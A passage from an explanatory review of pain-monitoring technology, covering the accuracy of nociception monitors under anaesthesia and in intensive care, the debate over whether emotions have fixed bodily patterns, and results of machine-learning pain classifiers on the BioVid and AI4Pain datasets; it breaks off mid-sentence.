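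Leftover sedation could explain part of it. In the study with the AUC of 0.43, ANI averaged 73 in deeply sedated patients and 59 in fully conscious ones, a difference of 14 points. The difference between patients with no pain and those who rated their pain at 6 or more was only 4 points (63 against 59). If the pain-free patients in another study were also the drowsy ones, ANI would appear to detect pain very well.

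Timing may matter for the same reason. In one study, Boselli measured ANI just before removing the breathing tube and asked patients about pain within ten minutes of their arrival in the recovery room. The AUC was 0.89, perhaps because the patients were not yet awake enough for fear or conversation to disturb the reading. The anaesthetic could also affect accuracy. In Boselli's other study, the AUC was 0.93 after propofol and 0.82 after anaesthetic gases, but Baroni and colleagues found no consensus on which drug works best with ANI. They also found that many accuracy studies did not report whether the person reading the monitor knew the patient's pain rating.

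In an experiment included in the review, Jess and colleagues gave twenty healthy, fully awake students painful shocks (with and without warning), a harmless stimulus and a sham stimulus. ANI fell by up to 25% but could not be used to distinguish between the painful, harmless and sham stimuli, probably because the students' hearts were responding to surprise or anticipation.

Even a monitor that distinguishes pain from no pain can raise many false alarms. In Boselli's first study, ANI detected severe pain with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 82%, but its positive predictive value was only 25%, meaning that three out of four alarms were false. Most alarms were false because few patients were in severe pain, about 6% judging by these figures.

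### Whether the score follows the force or the feeling

Choi and colleagues pressed a piston against the shins of ten volunteers until they rated their pain at 5 out of 10, then repeated this while the volunteers received remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid. Reaching a rating of 5 took an average force of 174 newtons with the drug and 98 without it. Although the volunteers reported the same pain, their heart rates rose more and ANI fell further at the higher force. In this experiment, heart rate and ANI followed the force more closely than the reported pain. SPI was about the same at both forces, so it followed the ratings better.

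The same team tested both monitors on ten women in labour. SPI averaged 47 when the women rated their pain at 5 and 52 when they rated it at 7, while ANI averaged 56 and 54. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both monitors distinguished pain from no pain, but the comparison was biased in their favour. The researchers compared the average score without pain to the most extreme score within two minutes of pain, and the most extreme score in any two minutes is likely to differ from an average even without pain.

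The evidence for the other monitors in awake people is no stronger. *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain* reports only a mild correlation for NOL and suggests that it may not suit moderate acute pain. Bardol and colleagues note that SPI is not recommended for awake patients and that many things besides pain affect their skin conductance.

### Two devices on 51 unconscious patients

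Intensive care units mostly use two behavioural scales for patients who can't report pain. The Behavioral Pain Scale (BPS), which Waydhas and colleagues compared with eye-tracked self-report, runs from 3 to 12 and scores the face, arms and ventilator tolerance. The Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) runs from 0 to 8 and scores the face, body movements, muscle tension and either ventilator tolerance or, if the patient has no breathing tube, sounds. CPOT therefore covers more patients. Both scales depend on working muscles, so a patient on a muscle-blocking drug gets the minimum score whatever they feel. Fratino and colleagues add that patients who can't move may react with a flushed face, clenched teeth or trembling, which are hard to quantify.

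A study in Brussels compared a pupillometer with a skin conductance monitor, neither of which depends on the patient moving. The 51 patients were unconscious because of brain injury or deep sedation, and 15 were also receiving muscle-blocking drugs. The researchers used the pupillometer to give each patient a series of shocks to one hand while they recorded skin conductance from the other.

| | Pupil score of 4 or less | Pupil score above 4 |
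|---|---|---|
| No skin conductance response | 17 | 19 |
| Skin conductance response | 6 | 9 |

The pupillometer indicated inadequate pain relief in 28 patients (55%), while only 15 (29%) had a detectable skin conductance response. Under the manufacturer's rule that one peak in 15 seconds means no pain, several of those 15 would also have counted as pain-free. The two devices agreed for 26 of the 51 patients. Chance would produce agreement for about 24 or 25, so kappa was only 0.06.

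The study's design may explain part of the disagreement. The shocks stopped as soon as the pupil had widened enough, so the patients with the most reactive pupils received the weakest shocks, and their sweat glands had less to respond to. The stimulation also rarely lasted more than ten seconds, while the skin monitor averaged its readings over 15 seconds. Fratino and colleagues suggest that sedatives, inflammation and poor circulation may affect the two nerve pathways differently. The study cannot show which device was right or whether any of the patients felt the shocks, but it does show that a patient's apparent need for pain relief could depend on which device is used.

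Comparing monitors with behavioural scales doesn't settle whether the monitors are reliable. Hum and colleagues describe three studies of ANI and BPS in intensive care. The correlation was −0.47 in 21 patients with brain injuries, −0.30 in 110 patients who were not in a coma, and absent in 41 deeply sedated patients. Hum and colleagues count all three as support for ANI, but agreement with BPS is weak support because BPS tracked self-report poorly in the study by Waydhas and colleagues.

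A better test, under way in Canada, compares NOL with self-report as well as behaviour. Gélinas, Shahiri and colleagues describe it in *Validation of the Nociception Level Index for the Detection of Nociception*, and planned to recruit intensive care patients until autumn 2025. There is much less evidence for people with lasting disorders of consciousness, such as a vegetative state. *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* found very few studies of skin conductance or pupil dilation, and notes that drooping eyelids or constricted pupils make the pupil hard to measure in some of these patients.

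### What else moves the signals

The nerves that respond to pain also keep blood pressure steady, regulate body temperature and prepare the body to move, so the monitors' scores change with many ordinary events.

| Cause | Likely effect on the signals |
|---|---|
| Fear or surprise | Faster heartbeat and sweating |
| Exertion or standing up | Faster heartbeat |
| Fever or inflammation | Faster heartbeat at rest |
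| Bleeding | Faster heartbeat and narrowed vessels |
| Beta-blockers | Smaller rise in heart rate, which can hide a response |
| Drugs that raise blood pressure | Narrowed vessels and higher NOL scores |
| Pacemaker or irregular heartbeat | Heartbeat intervals that no longer reflect nerve activity |
| Opioids | Smaller pupils that widen less |
| Anaesthetics and sedatives | Altered heart rhythm and weaker responses generally |
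| Atropine, some anti-nausea drugs, eye disease | Abnormal pupil size or reaction |

Suppose Mrs Novak, the invented resident, is sitting in her chair with pulse wave and heartbeat interval values of 60, which give an SPI of 40. When she stands up, the pulse wave value falls to 50 and the interval value to 40, and her SPI rises to 53, just above the usual limit. Her hip might hurt, but the effort of standing could produce the same numbers. If she took a beta-blocker that kept the interval value at 60, her SPI would be 47 and the monitor would miss any pain.

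Hirose and colleagues conclude that some monitors that combine signals are probably more sensitive to noxious stimuli than heart rate or blood pressure, but no more specific. That makes sense, because fear or bleeding can change several signals at once, so combining them doesn't reveal the cause. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2022) also report, in *Nociception monitors vs. standard practice for titration of opioid administration*, that SPI rises quickly after a stimulus but falls slowly once the stimulus stops.

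The monitors give no reading for some patients. In *A novel non-invasive nociceptive monitoring approach fit for intracerebral surgery*, NOL measurements succeeded in about 85% of patients. Irregular heartbeats, very small hands and severe obesity caused most of the failures. Irregular heartbeats are common in old age, so the failure rate could easily be higher in a nursing home.

### A weaker heart response in severe Alzheimer's disease

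Dementia may also change how people respond to pain. Beach, Huck and colleagues (2017), in *Altered Behavioral and Autonomic Pain Responses in Alzheimer's Disease*, pressed a gauge against the forearms of 24 healthy older adults and 20 people with Alzheimer's disease. They held each pressure for five seconds, scored behaviour from video on the PAINAD scale and recorded the change in heart rate.

People with Alzheimer's disease showed more pain behaviour than the healthy group, and those with severe disease showed about as much as those with milder disease. But heart rate rose less in severe disease than in milder disease, by about one standard deviation. That is a large difference, though only seven people had severe disease. The researchers excluded people with diabetes or a history of stroke and those taking beta-blockers, so these can't explain the result.

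A smaller heart response in people with Alzheimer's disease could mean less pain or less fear of the next press, but Beach and colleagues favour a third explanation, damage to the brain's control of the heart and blood vessels. They cite studies in which people with Alzheimer's also had weak sympathetic responses to tests that did not involve pain. If they are right, a heart-rate monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more pain as the disease advanced and patients lost the ability to speak. Software that reads the face could overestimate pain in the same person, because facial responses to pain tend to be exaggerated in Alzheimer's.

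### Trials of monitor-guided pain relief

A monitor that can't measure felt pain could still improve surgery by helping anaesthetists judge when to give less opioid. Ma and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials with 1,957 patients. Patients whose anaesthetists followed a monitor received 0.71 standard deviations less opioid during surgery, and their pain afterwards was practically the same (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.22).

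Later reviews are less favourable. *Comparison of different monitors for measurement of nociception during general anaesthesia* (Snoek, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) combined 38 trials with 3,412 patients and found that only pupillometry clearly reduced opioid use during surgery. The estimated reduction, 2.44 standard deviations, is implausibly large and very uncertain (0.52 to 4.35). Patients in the pupillometry groups also took longer to be ready to leave the recovery room. *Decision Support Tools for Adjusting Perioperative Opioid Dosing* (Sunde, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026) looked at the first 24 hours after surgery and found that monitors had no significant effect on pain, opioid use or side effects in the trials it pooled.

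Giving less opioid is not always better for the patient. *Nociception level-guided opioid administration in radical retropubic prostatectomy* describes a trial that randomly assigned 96 patients to have their opioid dosing guided by SPI, PPI, NOL or the anaesthetist's judgement. Hirose and colleagues report that NOL and PPI guidance reduced remifentanil use, but that patients in these groups had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol after surgery. Pain afterwards was similar in all four groups. Exceptions include the trial of NOL in abdominal surgery by Fuica, Krochek and colleagues (2022), *Reduced postoperative pain in patients receiving nociception monitor guided analgesia*, which found less pain afterwards. The paper lists Medasense, which makes the monitor, among its affiliations.

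The most recent pupillometry trial, *Pupillary Pain Index-Guided Postoperative Pain Therapy in ENT Surgery* (Windpassinger, Prusak and colleagues, 2026), randomised 62 patients having ear, nose or throat operations. In one group, anaesthetists measured a pupil score near the end of surgery, just before patients woke. If it was above 3, they gave a dose of the opioid piritramide and measured again every three minutes. The other group received standard care. Over the next two hours, the pupillometry group needed an average of 4.9 mg of piritramide and rated their pain at 2.0, compared with 6.5 mg and 2.6 in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

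The abstract describes this as a nearly 25% reduction in opioid use, but it leaves out the doses before waking, which were higher in the pupillometry group. With those included, the groups' totals differed by 3.0 mg. The paper says this favours pupillometry, but the sign of the difference and the higher doses during surgery suggest that the pupillometry group received more opioid in total.

In the trial, the last pupil score before waking also had a correlation of 0.30 with the first pain rating in the recovery room, so patients whose pupils reacted more to the shocks tended to wake up in slightly more pain. Pupillometry may therefore give some warning of later pain, but anaesthetists can use this method only while patients are unconscious.

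## Whether emotions have fixed bodily patterns

A monitor that reads only heart rate or sweating cannot tell pain from fear. A monitor that reads many signals might be able to, if pain and fear each have their own pattern across the heart, blood vessels, lungs and skin. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether emotions have such patterns. Most of their experiments concern anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness. The results matter for pain too, because many of PAINAD's false alarms in the UK nursing homes came from residents who were frightened or angry.

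### Fingerprints and populations

Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, compared two hypotheses. Under the fingerprint hypothesis, each emotion has a pattern of autonomic changes that is consistent (nearly every instance of the emotion has it) and specific (no other emotion has it). The pattern may vary a little but stays recognisable. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Robert Levenson are among the best-known defenders of this view.

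Under the population hypothesis, an emotion is a group of varied instances that people treat as alike. The body prepares for whatever the person is about to do. A frightened person's heart needs to pump more blood if they are about to run, but not if they freeze and listen. Researchers can still calculate an average pattern for fear, but it may match no actual case, just as no American family has the average 3.13 members. This hypothesis comes from the theory of constructed emotion, developed by Lisa Feldman Barrett, a senior author of the paper.

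For any one signal, the difference between the hypotheses comes down to a ratio:

share of variation due to emotion = variance between emotions / (variance between emotions + variance within emotions)

This share should be close to 1 for at least some combination of signals if emotions have strong fingerprints, and low if the population hypothesis is right. Siegel and colleagues predict a small standard deviation within each emotion under the fingerprint hypothesis and a large one under the population hypothesis, but they give no number for either, so results in the middle are open to argument.

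The test is also lopsided because a missing pattern counts against the fingerprint hypothesis, while the population hypothesis is compatible with average changes, no average changes, or even a distinctive average pattern, as long as individual cases vary widely. The population hypothesis's most distinctive claim is that this variation follows the demands of the situation. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this directly, because few experiments had varied or measured those demands.

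### The 2018 meta-analysis

Siegel and colleagues extracted 739 effects from papers published between 1950 and 2013. There were 202 studies according to their abstract and 204 according to the main text, with 8,443 participants in total. In these studies, researchers provoked emotions in adults in a laboratory, for example with films, imagined scenes or harassment during a task, and compared their autonomic signals with a resting baseline. A third of the effects were for heart rate, and most of the rest were for blood pressure, breathing and sweating. The team left out studies of older adults because autonomic responses change in later life, so the results provide little direct evidence about nursing-home residents.

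The table shows the average change from baseline in standard deviations. Brackets mark averages that did not differ significantly from zero, and a dash means there were only two results.

| State | Heart rate | Systolic blood pressure | Breathing rate | Bursts of sweating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.66 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Disgust | (0.07) | – | – | 0.48 |
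| Happiness | 0.33 | (0.37) | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Neutral task | (0.21) | 0.32 | (−0.09) | (0.15) |

Heart rate rose almost equally in anger and fear, and sweating increased by similar amounts in all five emotions. If heart rates in two states follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC for telling the states apart depends only on the gap between the averages:

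AUC = Φ(gap in standard deviations / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. For anger and fear, the gap is 0.03 and the AUC is 0.51, which is practically the same as guessing. For anger and disgust, the AUC is 0.62.

The averages differ between some emotions. The 95% confidence interval for heart rate in anger (0.39 to 0.66) lies entirely above the one for disgust (−0.15 to 0.28), and breathing also sped up more in anger than in happiness. Siegel and colleagues are right to conclude that none of the changes was specific to one emotion, since fear resembled anger on both measures. But a signal can help narrow down the possible emotions without being unique to one of them.

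Results for the same emotion also differed a great deal between studies. Sampling error explained only 17% of the variation in heart-rate results for fear and 35% for anger. The method of inducing the emotion, such as film or imagery, made no significant difference, and no group of study features explained more than 5% of the variation. Siegel and colleagues take this as evidence that variation is inherent to emotion. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the unexplained variation could also come from unrecorded differences between laboratories.

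The effect sizes are even less informative about how consistently individual people respond. For about half of the effect sizes, the researchers divided the average change by the spread of people's heart rates, which includes lasting differences between people. If that spread were 10 beats per minute, an effect size of 0.5 would mean an average rise of 5 beats per minute. Every participant's heart rate might have risen by 5, or half the participants' might have risen by 10 while the rest stayed the same. The effect size would be nearly the same in both cases, although only the first is a consistent response.

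The paper gives the share of average changes that were significant as 59.4% in the abstract but 62.8% (22 of 35) in the results section. The abstract appears to be right. The full results table has 37 combinations of signal and emotion with more than four effects each, and 22 of them (59.5%) are marked as significant. The table also matches the abstract's figure of 54% for combinations with at least moderate variation between studies (20 of 37), where the results section gives 16 of 35.

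The table also gives identical averages and confidence intervals for heart rate and diastolic blood pressure in sadness, although one is based on 32 effects and the other on nine. Its figures for sweating are the same for sadness as for anger. Copying errors seem likely, so the sadness row above deserves less trust than the others. Publication bias may also have inflated the effects. When the researchers assumed that journals strongly favoured significant results, the average effect for anger fell from 0.51 to 0.35 and the one for sadness from 0.30 to 0.14.

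### A classifier that saw anger too often

A pattern might exist across several signals even if no single signal shows it. Siegel and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the emotion from all the signals together, and tested it on cases not used in training. The last column of the table shows the total of its predictions of anger, fear, disgust and sadness.

| True state | Cases | Named correctly | Called anger | Called any unpleasant emotion |
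|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 75 | 46 (61%) | 46 | 61 (81%) |
| Fear | 37 | 4 (11%) | 11 | 30 (81%) |
| Disgust | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 | 13 (72%) |
| Sadness | 43 | 14 (33%) | 9 | 33 (77%) |
| Happiness | 39 | 5 (13%) | 11 | 26 (67%) |
| Neutral | 29 | 2 (7%) | 9 | 22 (76%) |

The classifier was right in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5%. Labeling every case "anger" would have been right in 75. The classifier correctly labeled 61% of the anger cases, but it also labeled 43 other cases "anger", so only 52% of its "anger" labels were correct. It labeled fear cases "anger" almost three times as often as "fear".

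This is a poor result for the fingerprint hypothesis, but the test was hard to pass. Each case was one study's average result for one emotion, and most studies had measured fewer than half of the signals. More than half of the data were estimates, produced by the kind of algorithm that film services use to predict ratings. A pattern that was clear in individual people could easily have disappeared.

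### Objections from defenders of bodily patterns

Levenson has argued since the 1990s that a strong emotion should produce the full bodily response, but that laboratory methods such as showing people still pictures are too weak to do so. Siegel and colleagues reply that the experiments were designed to produce textbook examples of each emotion, so they should have understated the variation found in everyday life. They also found that how rigorously a study induced the emotion had no significant effect. Neither reply settles the matter, because comparing a frightening film with a frightening memory doesn't show what happens in terror, and ethics committees would not approve an experiment that induced terror.

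Researchers also have no independent way to check that an induction worked. Most studies asked participants what they felt, and Siegel and colleagues describe self-report as the only method with empirical support. Emotion research therefore relies on the same reference standard as pain research and has the same difficulty with people who cannot answer.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an emotion. The neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs treat fear as an internal state defined by its function, meaning what triggers it and how it changes behaviour. On this account, the same state could make an animal freeze on one occasion and flee on another, so a varied heart rate would not show that the state was unreal. Siegel and colleagues object that this assumes a hidden essence behind the varied responses. On both accounts, the same fear can come with different heart rates,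 so the disagreement matters less than it seems for someone reading a monitor.

Critics have also named signals that might separate fear from anger, including blood vessel resistance and stomach activity. The meta-analysis could not test either. Blood vessel resistance rose by 0.74 standard deviations in anger, based on eight effects, but there was only one result for fear.

In *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (2010), Kreibig reviewed 134 publications and concluded, by contrast, that autonomic responses are considerably specific once emotions are divided into subtypes. For example, disgust at contamination may speed up the heart, while disgust at an injury slows it down. Averaging the two would give a change near zero, which is what the meta-analysis found for disgust. Siegel and colleagues criticise the review for recording the most common direction of each response without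 giving larger studies more weight. Using subtypes also risks circularity, because a researcher can always explain an unexpected heart rate by proposing another subtype. In a fair test, researchers would specify the subtypes and their patterns before collecting the data.

The most serious technical objection may be that most studies compare the average signal during a film with the average before it, although an emotion may last only seconds. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues, 2022) analysed eight signals second by second while 45 healthy older adults watched films meant to evoke awe, sadness, amusement, disgust or nurturant love. It found five recurring bodily states, each lasting several seconds on average, that differed between the films. Weaker versions also appeared while the participants sat quietly.

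These participants were closer in age to nursing-home residents than those in most such studies, but the study used only one film for each emotion. The amusing film showed a baby laughing and the disgusting one showed someone removing ear wax, so the differences in bodily states may be specific to these two films rather than to amusement and disgust in general. Laughter also changes breathing, whatever feeling causes it. The researchers excluded 14 of the 59 participants because too much of their data was missing, and people with dementia would probably tolerate the sensors less well.

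### Classifying emotions in individual people

Studies that record many signals from the same people have done much better than the classifier in the meta-analysis. In *Multivariate pattern classification reveals autonomic and experiential representations of discrete emotions*, Kragel and Labar (2013) played film and music clips meant to evoke fear, anger, sadness, surprise, contentment or amusement. They recorded sweating and the activity of the heart, lungs and stomach. A classifier identified the emotion from these signals 58.0% of the time. Guessing among six equally common emotions would be right about 17% of the time.

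A classifier using the participants' own ratings was right 88.2% of the time. Asking people was therefore far more accurate than measuring their physiological signals, even with equipment that no nursing home has. Another study, *Multivariate Discrimination of Emotion-Specific Autonomic Nervous System Activity*, used classification and found a pattern for every emotion tested except disgust.

If emotions have fixed bodily patterns, those patterns should also recur across studies. According to Siegel and colleagues, Kragel and Labar's patterns did not match those in an earlier study by Stephens and colleagues, although both studies used the same clips and methods. This mismatch is stronger evidence against fixed patterns than low accuracy would be, because different equipment or weaker films cannot easily explain it. It also means that a classifier with 58% accuracy in one laboratory might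 do much worse in another.

Kragel and Barrett, who have interpreted such results in opposite ways, later co-authored *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020), a study of whether emotion categories emerge from unlabelled data. The researchers used heart recordings from 46 people in daily life, who had described their feelings in their own words. For each person, they trained a classifier to recognise the three words that person used most.

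The classifier was right 47.1% of the time on average. To test whether this was better than chance, the researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times and retrained the classifier each time. One third would be too low a baseline, because most people used some words more than others, and a program that always chose the most common word would exceed it. The classifier's real accuracy was within the top 5% of the shuffled results, so the heart signals carried some information about the words. Accuracy varied between people and reached 82% for one of them.

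When a program sorted the recordings by similar heart activity, without being given the emotion labels, most groups contained a mixture of emotions. This fits the population hypothesis, but it does not rule out a fixed bodily pattern for each emotion, because grouping algorithms sort by whatever varies most, which could be posture, breathing or time since the last meal.

In the same paper, the researchers applied this approach to ratings of 908 short films on 14 scales, such as pleasantness, arousal and safety. A classifier trained with emotion labels recognised nine emotions with 47% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Without labels, the program found only three groups, one of which mixed awe, nostalgia, romance and three other feelings. Sorting without labels failed to recover emotions even from people's own descriptions of how they felt, so its failure with heart signals is not good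 evidence that the body lacks the information.

### The dispute over faces

Researchers have had the same argument about facial expressions, with direct consequences for software that reads them. In 2019, Barrett, Adolphs and three colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They concluded that people do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But how people express an emotion varies substantially between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can accompany different emotions or none, as when someone scowls while concentrating.

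A scowl has limited sensitivity and specificity as a sign of anger. It can raise the odds that someone is angry, but the observer would still be far from certain.

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal that year, that most of the disputed evidence concerns six emotions and one standard face for each. They argued that evidence against this simple scheme does not show that expression in general fails to convey emotion. People can tell apart many more feelings when they also consider voice, posture and situation.

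The two papers disagree more about theory than practice. Both give reasons to distrust software that matches a single frame to a standard face, and both treat context as informative. The reply gives more reason for optimism about systems that combine several sources. However, much of its evidence concerns how observers interpret expressions, and observers can agree about a face but be wrong about what the person feels, as they can with PAINAD. People with advanced dementia may also have lost some of the speech and gestures that a system could combine with facial expressions.

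### Pleasantness and arousal

Physiological signals might show whether a person feels good or bad (valence) even if they do not show which emotion the person has. That could be enough for a carer to start looking for a cause. Siegel and colleagues deliberately left valence and arousal for a separate report, so their conclusion about emotions does not rule this out or confirm it.

In their results, bursts of sweating increased by 0.45 to 0.61 standard deviations in all five emotions and by only 0.15 during neutral tasks, though the confidence intervals overlap. Sweating may therefore help to show that someone is aroused. It does not show whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, because the increase during happiness (0.50) was in the middle of the range for unpleasant emotions. Heart rate also rose about as much during happiness as during sadness.

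The classifier's errors support the same conclusion. It gave 137 of 173 unpleasant cases (79%) an unpleasant label, but it also gave one to 48 of the 68 happy or neutral cases (71%). As a detector of unpleasant emotion, it would have a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 29%, and an alarm would raise the odds that the emotion was unpleasant by only 12%. A classifier trained on valence might do better, since this one was trained to distinguish individual emotions and most of its training examples were unpleasant.

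Kragel and LaBar's results are more informative because they come from individuals. If valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, strongly shaped the bodily signals, a classifier should confuse fear with anger more often than with amusement. The classifier's errors followed valence and arousal when it used self-report, but not when it used autonomic signals. So the autonomic signals contained information about the emotions, but that information was not organised mainly by valence.

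The most direct test, reported in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (Hoemann, Khan and colleagues, 2020), took place outside the laboratory. Azari's team later used its heart recordings. Participants wore sensors for about 14 eight-hour days. Whenever the time between their heartbeats changed sharply and they had not moved for 30 seconds, they received a phone prompt to describe what they were feeling and rate its valence and arousal from −50 to 50.

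The researchers sorted each person's recordings by six measures of heart function and found three to eight recurring patterns in each person. Within a single pattern, ratings spanned an average of 46 points for valence and 47 for arousal on a 100-point scale. The same pattern could therefore accompany quite different feelings.

This is evidence against inferring everyday moods from heart activity, but weaker evidence against detecting severe distress. The average valence rating was 10, which is mildly pleasant, so the study probably captured few moments of great suffering. It also recorded only moments when heart rhythm had already changed, which removed much of the contrast between calm and excited states. The researchers left out sweating because they could not reliably separate its signals from artefacts.

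The face may be a better guide to valence than the heart is. Siegel and colleagues note that activity in the two facial muscles researchers measure most often, one for frowning and one for smiling, generally follows how unpleasant or pleasant an experience is, not any specific emotion. The frowning muscle lowers the brow, one of the movements that pain-reading software scores. A lowered brow could then be reasonable evidence that Mrs Novak, the invented resident, dislikes what is happening, but poor evidence that her hip hurts.

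Valence has also been hard to read from brain activity. In *Pattern classification based on the amygdala does not predict an individual's response*, a classifier used whole-brain scans to label the pictures participants saw as negative, neutral or positive. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and its accuracy was statistically significant in only about half of the 112 participants. But pictures in a scanner are mild stimuli, so Levenson's objection applies here too.

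### Whether pain is different

Pain is in some ways easier to infer from bodily signals than emotion is. Researchers can apply a measured amount of heat or pressure, but they have no comparable way to induce a set amount of anger. Specialised nerve endings also detect harmful stimuli, and their signals affect the heart and blood vessels by a known route. The success of the Analgesia Nociception Index in detecting shocks under anaesthesia shows that the bodily response to nociception can be consistent.

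Specificity is harder to achieve because the nerves at the end of that route also respond to fear and effort. In awake students, the same index could not distinguish painful shocks from harmless and sham ones.

The bodily pattern of felt pain may also vary from one instance to the next. A heel prick, a toothache, an arthritic hip and constipation can all hurt, but they call for different actions. When Mrs Novak's hip hurts, she may hold still to protect it or push the carer away, and pushing makes her heart work harder. If the body prepares for action, as the population hypothesis holds, equally bad pain could produce different heart rates. Fear of falling could also lead her to push the carer away, and then pain and fear would look alike.

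*Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau, 2019) reports that even for fear, the feeling and the bodily response do not always match. The same seems to hold for pain, since in volunteers given an opioid, heart activity followed the force applied more closely than it followed the pain they reported.

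If patterns differ between people and situations, it is more promising to compare each person's responses with their own earlier responses in the same situation. Siegel and colleagues suggest that machine learning might identify an individual's emotions from their autonomic signals, even if no pattern holds for everyone. A nursing home could record how a resident's heart and face respond each morning when the same carer helps her stand, and look for days when her responses are unusual.

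Those days are hard to label, because someone must identify when she was in pain for a program to learn her personal pattern, and she can no longer say. She could have supplied labels while her dementia was mild. But heart responses to pressure appear to weaken in severe Alzheimer's disease, so a pattern learned earlier might miss her pain now.

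## Classifiers trained on recordings of pain and stress

Researchers training software to recognise pain from body signals need thousands of examples in which they know whether the person was in pain. They usually get these by causing pain in healthy volunteers with heat or electric shocks while sensors record the volunteers' heart, skin and breathing. They cut the recordings into windows of a few seconds and label each one, for example as "no pain" or "high pain". They then train a model to predict the labels of windows that were not in its training data.

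### How a window gets its label

The BioVid Heat Pain Database, one of the most widely used collections, contains recordings of 87 volunteers who had a heating device on the right arm. *Multi-task Neural Networks for Personalized Pain Recognition from Physiological Signals* (2017) describes the procedure. Before recording, the researchers found the temperature at which each volunteer began to feel pain and the temperature at which the pain became unacceptable. These became levels 1 and 4, with levels 2 and 3 in between. Each volunteer then received every level 20 times in random order, along with 20 measurements at a painless 32 °C. One 5.5-second window per measurement gives 87 × 5 × 20 = 8,700 windows.

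Each window is labeled with the temperature, which depends on self-report only through the two limits the researchers measured once, before the recording. If a volunteer gets used to the heat, the last stimulus at level 3 may hurt less than the first, but both windows have the same label. Suppose that only 80 of 100 stimuli at level 4 hurt. A thermometer on the heating device would match all 100 labels, while a perfect detector of felt pain would match only 80 and appear less accurate.

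The AI4Pain data, from the University of Canberra, have the same limitation. The researchers gave 65 volunteers electric shocks through electrodes on the forearm and hand. *Multi-Representation Diagrams for Pain Recognition* (Gkikas, Kyprakis and Tsiknakis, 2025) reports that "low pain" means the weakest stimulus that the volunteer found painful, and "high pain" means the strongest that they could tolerate. A volunteer who stopped at a pain of 5 out of 10 would therefore get the same "high pain" label as one who stopped at 9.

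### Scores on BioVid and AI4Pain

For the 2025 AI4Pain challenge, the organisers gave teams recordings of skin conductance, pulse, breathing and blood oxygen. The teams received labelled recordings from 41 people for training and 12 for validation (comparing versions of a model), while the labels for another 12 were kept secret for the final test. Each team had five attempts at the test (AI4Pain Grand Challenge, *Data and Protocol*, 2025). The winning team, from the University of Zaragoza, reached 70.11% accuracy and the runner-up 62.93% (AI4Pain Grand Challenge, *challenge results*, 2025). The organisers' own simple model reached 52.30% (AI4Pain Grand Challenge, *baseline results*).

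Researchers using BioVid usually leave out one volunteer, train the model on the rest, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for everyone. Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment*, collected the results of such tests and added their own. Since tasks with more classes are harder to guess, the last column of the table shows how far each model got from guessing to a perfect score:

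progress = (accuracy − accuracy by guessing) / (1 − accuracy by guessing)

| Data and task | Guessing | Accuracy on new people | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioVid, no pain or highest level (best score) | 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| BioVid, no pain or lowest level (Hihn and colleagues) | 50% | 61.3% | 0.23 |
| BioVid, all five levels (best score) | 20% | 39.2% | 0.24 |
| AI4Pain 2025, three levels (winner) | 33% | 70.1% | 0.55 |
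| AI4Pain 2025, three levels (organisers' model) | 33% | 52.3% | 0.28 |

The 87.5% comes from the easiest comparison, between painless warmth and the most heat a volunteer would accept. With the mildest painful heat, accuracy was only 61%. On SenseEmotion, a similar collection from 45 volunteers, it was 52%, barely better than guessing. A nurse can notice pain at the limit of what a person can bear without a machine, if the person shows it. The models did much worse on mild and moderate pain, which are easier to overlook.

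Some published scores also leave out part of the group. *Transformer Encoder with Multiscale Deep Learning for Pain Classification Using Physiological Signals* (2023) notes that one BioVid study removed 20 of the 87 volunteers. If those 20 showed little physical reaction to the heat, removing them would have raised the score, but a hospital can't exclude its least reactive patients.

### Pulse and breathing in November 2026

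*Multimodal BVP and Respiration for Automated Pain Recognition with Hankel-FCN* (Becchetti, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that used only pulse and breathing from the AI4Pain recordings. The model first turns each signal into a grid in which every row is a slightly delayed copy of the row above, so that the network can detect how the signal changes over time. Tested on each of the 65 volunteers in turn, the model had an average accuracy of 67.09% on the three classes, compared with 58.08% using pulse alone and 52.74% using breathing alone. The grid added about 4.5 percentage points, but the confidence interval (−0.1 to 9.1) just includes zero.

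The paper's comparison table omits the challenge winner's 70.11%, which came from a different kind of test. The two results are hard to rank anyway, because accuracy in the November study had a standard deviation of about 13 points between volunteers. If the winner's accuracy varied as much, an average over 12 people would be uncertain by about 8 points either way.

The origin of the "no pain" windows matters more. Half came from the minute before the first shock and half from the ends of rest periods. Becchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the model may therefore have learned differences in the recording situation as well as in pain. They also rescaled every window to the same average and spread, which makes people easier to compare but discards the size of the pulse wave, one of the signs of nociception that the Surgical Pleth Index uses.

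### Whether pain is in the arm or the hand

For the 2026 challenge, the organisers changed the task to telling apart no pain, pain in the arm and pain in the hand. Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling*, report their results as F1 scores, which combine two measures:

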